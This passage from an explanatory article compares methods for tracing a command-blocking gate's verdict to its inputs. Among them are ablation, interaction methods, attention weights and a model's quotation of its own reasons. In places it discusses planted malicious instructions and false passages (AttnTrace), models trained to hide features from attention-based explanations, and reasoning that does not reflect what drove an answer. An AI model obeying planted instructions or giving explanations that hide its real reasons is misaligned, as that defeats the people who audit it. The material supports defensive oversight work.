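| Q, then P | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each sentence gets 0.4. The values always add up to the difference in score between the full input and the empty one, here 0.8, so the calculation can't miss a cause the way leave-one-out did.

The drawback is that an exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the sources, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n sources. The five-sentence upload has only 32 subsets, so an operator could run them all, including the one that contains only the hour, but a 20-sentence record has more than a million.

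### How ContextCite works

ContextCite estimates the effect of every source from a few dozen runs. For a language model that has produced some output from an input, it works as follows:

1. Split the input into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random ablation, in which each source has an even chance of staying or going. Write it as a row of ones and zeros, v, with a 1 for each source that stays.
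3. Run the model on what is left and record f(v), the probability that it would give the original output. For generated text, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens.
4. Convert the probability to a logit, ln(f / (1 − f)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times or more.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from v, and read its weights as the scores.

The logit is there because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a linear model's predictions can. It also stretches differences near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is 2.40 on the logit scale, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.51 is 0.37, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large change in probability.

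The linear model has the form

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where b is the prediction for an empty input and wᵢ is the predicted effect of including source i. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit it with LASSO, a type of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero, which makes the model sparse.

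In the example of the repeated warning, an input with P, Q or both has a logit of 2.20, and an input with neither has −2.20. Without the penalty, a linear fit to these four cases gives each sentence a weight of 2.20, so it identifies the cause that leave-one-out missed. But it predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither sentence, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, when the real figures are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. An operator relying on the fit would wrongly expect removing one sentence to weaken the verdict.

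Regression usually needs at least as many observations as there are weights to estimate. ContextCite needs fewer because most sources have no effect. When k of the d sources have an effect, the number of ablations it needs grows in proportion to k × log(d). Going from 100 sentences to 200 raises the logarithm by only 15%. In one example, 32 ablations are enough to identify which two of 98 sentences about Antarctica led to a statement about the weather there. The effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model describes this case well.

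A linear fit can also produce Shapley values. Kernel SHAP does this by giving much more weight to ablations that keep almost all or almost none of the sources. With ten sources, an ablation that keeps one counts 70 times as much as an ablation that keeps five. ContextCite weights every ablation equally. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two, equal weighting found more influential sources, particularly when there were few ablations.

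### How well it identifies influential sources

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. Hotpot QA contains questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarize. The researchers scored each sentence of the model's response separately, using 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations.

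The evaluation used two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is how far the logarithm of the output's probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together, for k = 1, 3 and 5. It resembles comprehensiveness on a different scale. The linear datamodeling score uses a new set of random ablations. For each ablation, the scores of the remaining sources are added up, and the measure is the rank correlation between these totals and the model's actual probabilities. It equals 1 if the source scores put all the ablations in the right order.

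With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient size, similarity in meaning between source and output, and attention weights. Attention weights came close on one model but did badly on the other. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one source is removed (k = 1), because it picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop. But the five sources that cause the largest drops individually aren't always the five that cause the largest drop together. More ablations improved ContextCite's results, and smaller tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B gave similar results. The scores predicted the effects of ablations less well when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

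These tests measure faithfulness much better than comparison with human markings does. However, they delete text, as the method itself does, so they assume that deletion is a fair way to test a model, which some researchers dispute. The tasks were summaries and factual questions, where a statement often depends on one or two sentences. A verdict that weighs twenty weak signals would need more ablations, and a linear model might fit it poorly.

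### Where ContextCite fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to break down when many sources contain the same information. Security logs are full of such repetition. If five log lines record the same failed login, a random ablation removes all five with a probability of 1 in 32, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations removes them all. With ten copies, the chance is 97%. When no ablation removes every copy, the regression has no data in which the verdict's probability falls, so it gives each copy a score near zero, just as leave-one-out does.

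A suggested check is to set aside a few ablations and see whether the scores predict them. This is good practice, but it won't catch the problem when the same log line appears ten times, because nearly every ablation used for checking will contain a copy too. One more run with every source removed would reveal it. If the probability of the verdict falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and no source has a high score, the method has missed something. An operator can also group identical log lines into a single source before starting.

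The other main limit the paper describes concerns statements that follow from the model's own earlier statements. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the birth year to the input. But when it scores the statement about his age, the model's sentence about 1990 is still there, so removing the original source may have no effect.

*Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement in a multi-turn conversation to the earlier turns that influenced it, then repeats the process on those turns until it reaches the original sources. Combining this procedure with ContextCite improved every measure on all four models tested. Each ContextCite call requires 64 runs over the conversation, and one trace may need several calls.

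A supporting passage can also get a low score because the model learned the fact in training. In one ContextCite example, the question is which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented. The article's opening sentence identifies him as a Liberal but scores only 0.04, whereas the top source for a question about the musician Steven Wilson scores 1.82. Prior knowledge could explain the low score, but so could repetition, since the article mentions the Liberals elsewhere. A gate also has prior knowledge, so if it gives "block" a probability of 0.3 before reading any text, no excerpt can account for that part of the verdict.

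### Cheaper scores for single sources

Several later methods reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines three shortcuts. The first stores intermediate results for the text before the deletion so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the runs 1.6 times faster. The second removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. The third replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family.

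In tests of these shortcuts with Llama models and Hotpot QA questions, the score for removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from a model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 8 billion and 0.88 with those from a model with 1 billion. Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. At that speed, scoring the sources takes a thirtieth of the time the large model took to write its response.

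A correlation of 0.94 across many sentences still leaves room for the smaller model to be wrong about any one verdict, and the errors may well fall on unusual inputs. If the larger model had learned to rely on the hour and the smaller one hadn't, the record would again omit the hour. AttriBoT also tests a safer option, in which the smaller model discards unlikely sources and the model that gave the verdict scores the rest. With only ten sources left, the 8-billion-parameter model had kept 85% of those that stood out for the larger model.

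Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but they compare the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token before and after. Their score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Across three question-answering datasets and four language models, their method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier ones, including ContextCite, and up to three times as fast. ContextCite with 32 runs still needs less compute for inputs of more than 32 sentences.

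"Accurate" here means the top-scoring sentence was the one people had marked as containing the answer. This tests plausibility, and it would count against a method that correctly reported the hour. The divergence also has no sign, so a sentence containing evidence against the verdict can score as highly as one that supported it. For a yes/no answer, the distribution has only two entries, so the method adds little to ordinary leave-one-out.

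*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, which Liaw, Mehta and colleagues published in November 2026, has the strongest mathematical guarantee. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score at once, to within an error of about ε, using a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. This number doesn't depend on the length of the input, so a log of 10,000 lines needs no more runs than one of 1,000. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

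The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. The model's output must change smoothly as the algorithm gradually turns down each token instead of deleting it, and complicated interactions must have little effect. Experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with this assumption. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internals to turn tokens down and compute gradients, so it can't be used on models that an operator can reach only through an API.

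At the other extreme, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to identify influential sentences, then explains new outputs without running the original model. Each explanation takes very little compute, but the method loses the main advantage of ablation because the explanation is a prediction about the original model instead of a test of it.

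None of the shortcuts to leave-one-out solves the problem of the repeated warning. Liaw and colleagues' algorithm would accurately estimate that the two copies, P and Q, each score zero. AttriBoT can do worse if the copies are in different paragraphs, because each paragraph would score zero and the method might discard both.

### Sources that work together

Shapley values identify a repeated warning, but they are the same when two passages are harmless apart and suspicious together, such as a request to refund $45 and a proposed refund of $450. In this example, the probability of a block is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise.

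| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both passages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The last row shows the interaction, which is the probability with both passages, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. A negative interaction means the passages duplicate each other, so a reviewer could read either one. A positive interaction means the reviewer needs both to see the problem. A linear fit on the logit scale doesn't distinguish these cases either. It gives every passage a weight of 2.20 and explains two thirds of the variation in both columns. Adding a term for the pair would explain all of it.

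With 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Earlier methods could handle about 20 sources. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are strong. It uses an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which sources to hide in each run. Each strong interaction leaves its own pattern across the runs, which the decoder uses to identify the sources involved.

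When random parts of a long input were hidden, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each source separately. For one Hotpot QA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a combined effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The same approach could reveal a gate that blocks any command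 in which certain words appear together, whatever the command does.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 sources. *ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), gets equally good results with about a tenth as many. It relies on the tendency of language models to respond to groups of sources in a nested way, so that when a group has a strong joint effect, the smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX runs the model with random sets of sources removed, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, it predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit, the kind of model ContextCite uses. It also kept improving with more runs after the linear fit had stopped.

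Reading the results is harder. Butler and colleagues needed around 200 terms to describe a model's behaviour on one input without losing accuracy, far too many for a closing note on an alert. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand can be slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the human markings used to check SPEX are a flat list, and questions whether they are comparable with SPEX's combinations of sources. A gate could file only the strongest interaction, as a group of passages to read together, which for the refund would be the two amounts.

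### Applying the method to a decision model

With a decision model, ContextCite doesn't have to calculate the probability of a whole paragraph of generated text, which requires a service that reveals token probabilities. The model also writes no earlier statements of its own, but the record it judges may contain statements written by an agent. If the agent wrote "the user has approved this upload", ablation may trace the verdict to that sentence but no further, even if the user approved something else.

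The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, and services may round their answers to exactly 0 or 1. OpenAI's API returned exactly 0.0 in Willison's example. An operator would have to replace such values with something like 0.001, and the choice affects the scores, because the logit of 0.001 is −6.9 and that of 0.0001 is −9.2.

The table's cost estimates assume a record of 2,000 tokens, divided into 100 sentences of equal length. ContextCite keeps half the sources on average, so a typical ablation has 1,000 tokens and 32 ablations have about 32,000. The estimates also assume that the interaction methods delete half the sentences in each run. The prices per million input tokens are $0.042 for Jev and $0.10 for OpenAI's decision model, the latter as given by Willison. Output is free for both models.

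| | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $0.042 | Cost at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdict | 1 | 2,000 | $0.00008 | $0.0002 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 32,000 | $0.0013 | $0.0032 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 198,000 | $0.0083 | $0.020 |
| ProxySPEX | about 2,000 | 2 million | $0.08 | $0.20 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | 20 million | $0.84 | $2.00 |

ContextCite costs about a seventh of a cent at the lower price and a third of a cent at the higher one, either way 16 times the cost of the verdict. Text kept in every run adds to the cost, so a 300-token company policy would raise it by 30%. General models can be much more expensive. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, the same 32,000 tokens would cost $0.0064 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 with GPT-6 Astra, before output charges.

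A company that checks a million commands a day would pay $84 for the verdicts at the lower price and $1,344 more to run ContextCite on all of them. Testing only the blocked commands would cost less, but the company would learn nothing about the commands it let through. The extra runs needn't delay the gate, because they can run in parallel after the verdict. If the gate asks several questions in one request, as Microsoft's does, the same 32 runs provide scores for every answer.

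To turn the scores into an excerpt, the operator could take the highest-scoring sentences and run the model twice more to measure their comprehensiveness and sufficiency gap. The run without those sentences also shows whether the probability falls below the blocking threshold, which the logit scores can't show reliably. Another eight ablations would give a rough check on the linear fit. These extra runs bring the total to about 42,000 tokens, or $0.0018 at the lower price.

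The method can also help reviewers examine an allowed command. If deleting "the user has approved this upload" raises the probability of a block from 0.05 to 0.85, that sentence was keeping the command from being blocked, and a reviewer should check whether it is true. If no deletion makes much difference, the operator can file the verdict without an excerpt, whereas a selector has to pass along some text even when nothing in the input stands out.

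## Reading attention weights as an explanation

Ablation needs extra runs because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An operator with access to the model's internals could avoid those runs by using attention weights, which most language models compute as they process text. Each weight sets how much one position in the text draws on another. The operator could shade every word by its weight and record the darkest sentence as the excerpt.

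### How attention works

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each position in the text holds a vector (a list of numbers) that starts out representing a single token. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information between positions. To update one position, a head turns that position's vector into a query, q. It also turns the vector at every position j that it can draw on into a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. It then computes:

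score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weight: αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output: α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The product q · kⱼ is large when the query and the key match well, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

For the three-word input "midnight password upload", a head at the position where the model computes its answer might give the words scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. To keep the arithmetic short, each value in this example is a single number: 1 for "midnight", 3 for "password" and 2 for "upload". The output is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 2.58, and most of it comes from "password".

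Attention weights look like shares of the credit for the output, and the model computes them anyway. Using them to highlight an excerpt therefore takes almost no extra computation, whereas ContextCite typically needs 32 or more runs of the model. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, so the method doesn't work with services that return only an answer.

### The dispute of 2019

Many researchers had presented attention weights as explanations before Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the end. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and carry information forward. They reasoned that if the weights explain the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

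Jain and Wallace measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On long film reviews, attention weights had an average correlation of about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores and 0.37 with gradients. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. On most datasets, leave-one-out scores agreed much better with gradients than with attention. The recurrent part of the network seemed to cause attention's weak agreement with the other measures. When they replaced it with a simple component that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

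They then changed the attention weights in trained networks directly. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the network had put a heavy weight on "waste", as a reader might expect. The search moved that weight to "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would suggest different reasons for the same prediction.

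The main exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are very strong signals. A gate that blocks commands because of one unmistakable string might behave the same way.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), an independent study from the same year, used a less demanding test. Serrano and Smith checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the network had processed the words before that point. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the network chose a different class. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight changed the decision more often, but in 84% to 90% of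 texts neither removal did. This surprised them because the networks usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one at a time, largest first, until the decision changed. When they ranked by gradient instead, the decision often changed after fewer removals. In every network with a component that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without such a component, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

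In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, separately for each text, and without the part of the network that normally computes them. A film review in their data averages 179 words, and the network condenses it into a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

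"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a network's predictions. The simplest was to set all the weights to the same value and see whether the network performed worse. On two news datasets the F1 score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Those tasks didn't need attention, so they couldn't show whether attention explains the network's predictions.

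Wiegreffe and Pinter tested how much attention weights vary by chance by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting point. The weights were similar across the eight networks for single sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising.

For the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simpler model and an adversary. The simpler model processes each word separately, and they made it use attention weights from elsewhere. The adversary was a complete network trained to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1 scores.

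| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler model, the recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
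| Simpler model, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original ones.

But the adversaries did copy the original model's predictions. On film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original's, even though its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The weights could differ substantially, though not as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. This may not hold for every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether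 one sentence follows from another. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train a model so that its attention weights look innocuous and hide a feature it still uses.

Two of the original claims therefore still hold after the reply, at least for recurrent networks that classify text. The weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance, and networks with quite different weights can give the same predictions. The reply did undermine the idea that the weights are arbitrary, since a separate model could use them effectively. But that doesn't make them faithful, because it shows that heavily weighted words are relevant to the right answer more than that they caused the prediction. For the blocked upload, the sentence about the password file could pass such a test even if it had little or no effect on the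 verdict.

The two sides later worked together on FRESH, which can use attention scores to select its snippets but doesn't rely on those scores as an explanation.

### Why the weights mislead in transformers

The networks in these experiments had one or two attention layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small transformer, has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128. A highlight usually shows an average over all of a model's heads.

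Averaging hides how information moves between positions. After the first layer, the vector at "password" may already contain much information about "midnight". A later head that puts a heavy weight on that position draws on this mixed information, but the highlight attributes all of it to "password". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, an early transformer. A position's original word usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector, but that word's share fell from layer to layer.

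Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to correct for this by following the weights back through the layers. It multiplies the weights along each path from a word to the output and adds up the products. Each position also carries its own contents from one layer to the next. In the version that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes, rollout accounts for this by halving every weight and adding 0.5 to the weight a position puts on itself.

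Suppose that in the first of two layers, the position of "password" puts a weight of 0.8 on "midnight" and 0.2 on itself, while every other position draws only on itself. In the second layer, the answer position uses the earlier example's weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. After halving, "midnight" contributes 0.045 directly and 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.13 through "password", for a total of 0.18. "Password" contributes 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.20. The last layer's weights made "password" look seven times as important as "midnight", but the two contributions are nearly equal.

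Rollout is still an approximation because, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions, it describes only the influence that passes through attention. Each layer also contains components that rescale and transform the vectors.

A second problem is that a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a small vector adds little. If the values for "midnight", "password" and "upload" in the three-word example were 10, 0.1 and 2 instead of 1, 3 and 2, their contributions would be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.49. The weights would be the same, so highlighting the largest weight would still mark "password", even though it contributes the least.

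Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT put large weights on punctuation and on the special token that separates two passages, but the vectors at those positions were short and contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator but only −0.06 for ordinary words, so an ordinary word's weight is almost unrelated to the length of the vector it multiplies.

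In large models, much of the attention goes to a token with no useful content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that for a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker at the beginning of the text. The share of attention heads that gave this marker an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

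Attention heads can put weight on the first token because their weights must add up to 1 even when they have nothing to contribute. The first token has an unusually small value vector, so putting weight there leaves the position being updated almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. They argue that putting weight on the first token helps deep models by limiting how much information mixes between positions.

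Software can leave the opening marker out of a highlight, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token can attract this attention even if it is an ordinary word. If a gate's input began with a timestamp and had no opening marker, the highlight might pick out the hour whether or not the hour affected the verdict.

Long inputs also weaken the link between a head's weights and its output. Brunner and colleagues proved that when an input has more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output. For example, if one value vector is the average of two others, moving weight from it to the other two in equal parts leaves the output unchanged. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) qualifies this result, because the size of the key vectors limits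 which weights a head can compute.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention weights over all heads counts the idle heads as much as the useful ones. AT2, a method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), learns how much to rely on each head. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads a report on an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 puts heavy weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads put more weight on unrelated words.

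AT2 gives each source the score

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_H a_H

where a₁ is the attention that the first head gives to the source while the model writes its output, H is the number of heads, and each θ is a coefficient that says how far to rely on that head. To find the coefficients, the method takes 2,000 training examples and runs 32 random ablations on each. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of the ablations as well as possible. The same coefficients then serve for new inputs, so the method doesn't need to ablate those at all.

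Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using summarization and three kinds of question answering. They used the same two measures as for ContextCite. AT2 performed about as well as a linear model fitted to many ablations of each example. Plain averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself.

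Training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an output takes less than half the time of one run, even when the software has to recompute attention weights that it didn't store. If the alternative is 32 ablations per verdict, AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 verdicts. A company that checks a million commands a day would reach that number in three minutes. It would have to retrain the coefficients for each new model, because they describe the attention heads of one model.

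*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, using the attention of 1,152 heads in one configuration. The method learns only from examples the model answered correctly. Copying that choice would be risky for a security team, because the verdicts it most needs to explain are often wrong.

### Tracing planted text

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention to find the passages that an attacker planted in a long input to control a model's output. They identified two faults in simply averaging attention over every token in a passage. Attention within a passage tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging dilutes the signal. And when several passages could each have produced the output, the attention is split between them, which makes each one look less important.

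AttnTrace scores a passage by its five most heavily weighted tokens. It also computes these scores on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. Competing passages appear together less often in these smaller inputs, so each has a better chance of standing out, which helps with the problem of the repeated warning.

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to compare methods for identifying the most influential passages in a text. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In another, they supplied five passages of false information with each question from Hotpot QA. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of these that the attacker had planted.

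| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false information | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Plain average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was the most precise method on both tasks and much faster than the ablation methods, though the time gap probably overstates its advantage. AttnTrace runs the model 30 times on shortened inputs, so ContextCite with 32 ablations shouldn't take 19 times as long. The comparison presumably used several hundred ablations. The design also puts leave-one-out at a particular disadvantage, because removing one planted passage left four others to take its place.

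Running the model on each passage alone was nearly as precise as AttnTrace at finding planted instructions, and about five times as fast. This method needs no attention weights, but it can miss passages that are harmful only in combination. When two planted passages had to work together, AttnTrace found 98% of the planted instructions and 99% of the false information.

Precision here measures whether a method finds text that the researchers planted, which isn't quite the same as finding what caused the output. Wang and colleagues also provide more direct evidence from an ablation test. With three copies of a basic malicious instruction in the input, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded 1% of the time.

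AT2 did worse than plain averaging on all three datasets with false information, by 0.24 on one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads that matter for one task may not matter for another. That would conflict with the finding that AT2's coefficients work about as well when learned from general training data. The tasks and measures differ, so both results may be right, but an operator can't assume that coefficients learned from ordinary questions will work for security verdicts.

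For models with hidden weights, Wang and colleagues run AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. When GPT-5 generated the outputs, this method still found 92% of the planted passages. A blatant instruction probably influences both models similarly, but if a gate relies on the time of day, the stand-in may not.

### Checking attention against ablation

Attention can provide a first estimate that takes little compute when the operator has the weights of the model that gave the verdict and has fitted attention-based scores to ablations of that model on similar inputs. Before relying on the scores, the operator should check whether they predict the results of new random ablations on verdicts that weren't used in the fitting. It makes sense to check blocked commands, allowed commands, and unusual kinds of input separately, because a good average could hide failures in the rare cases that matter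 most.

Each excerpt also needs its own check, which takes two runs. One run uses the input without the excerpt to measure comprehensiveness, and the other uses only the excerpt to measure the sufficiency gap. Together they read the input once, so the check takes about as much compute as a second verdict. If the excerpt fails, the operator can use ablation for that verdict instead.

If the attention weights had pointed to the sentence about the password file as the reason for blocking the upload, these two runs would have shown that it was not.

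## Asking the model to quote its own reasons

The easiest way to get an excerpt is to ask the model for one. If a general language model acts as the gate, the operator can add a line to the prompt asking it to quote the text behind its verdict. The result is a self-quotation. Decision models can't produce one because they return no text.

Self-quotation works with closed models because it needs no access to their internals. It also requires little extra computation. Quoting the sentence about the password file takes six words of output and no extra runs. The quotation is easy to read, and a program can check it against the input. Some systems simplify the check by numbering the sentences and asking the model only for the numbers. Ordinary code then copies the text, so the model can't misquote it, although it can still give a number that doesn't exist.

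But this procedure doesn't ensure that the quoted text caused the verdict, so the model could quote the password file even if the time of day caused the block.

### Before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If the model writes "block" and then quotes sentence C, the quotation can't have caused the verdict, because it didn't exist yet. If the model quotes C first, the quotation may affect the verdict, but it doesn't have to, because the full description, including the hour, is still in the input.

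An operator can test this by stopping the model after it writes its quotation, replacing the quotation with a different sentence from the input, and letting the model continue to its verdict. Suppose the model quotes sentence C and then gives "block" a probability of 0.92. If the probability is 0.91 after the operator swaps in sentence A, about the build logs, the quotation had almost no effect. If it falls to 0.50, the verdict depended on which sentence the model had quoted.

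This test changes only the quoted copy of C and leaves the original sentence in the input. C could therefore influence the verdict directly even if quoting it makes no difference, and the operator needs ablation to check. The test also doesn't show why the model chose C. The verdict to block may have been settled before the model wrote anything, as can happen with a selector.

Researchers have run similar tests on chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied substantially by task, so a security team would have to run the test on the kind of verdict it relies on.

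In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict news events, answer immediately by filling in an empty reasoning section for it. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets from other news sources. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of the wrong immediate answers. If a gate behaves the same way, its verdict is often in effect fixed before it writes the quotations, even when the quotations appear first.

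Asking for a quotation can also change the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, points out that asking a model for an explanation can affect its accuracy, sometimes for the worse. An operator who starts requiring a gate to quote before it decides should treat it as a new gate and recheck its thresholds.

### Masking the quoted words

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked language models to classify a text and name the words that mattered most. They then masked those words and asked the models to classify the text again. If the named words had caused the first answer, masking them should often change it.

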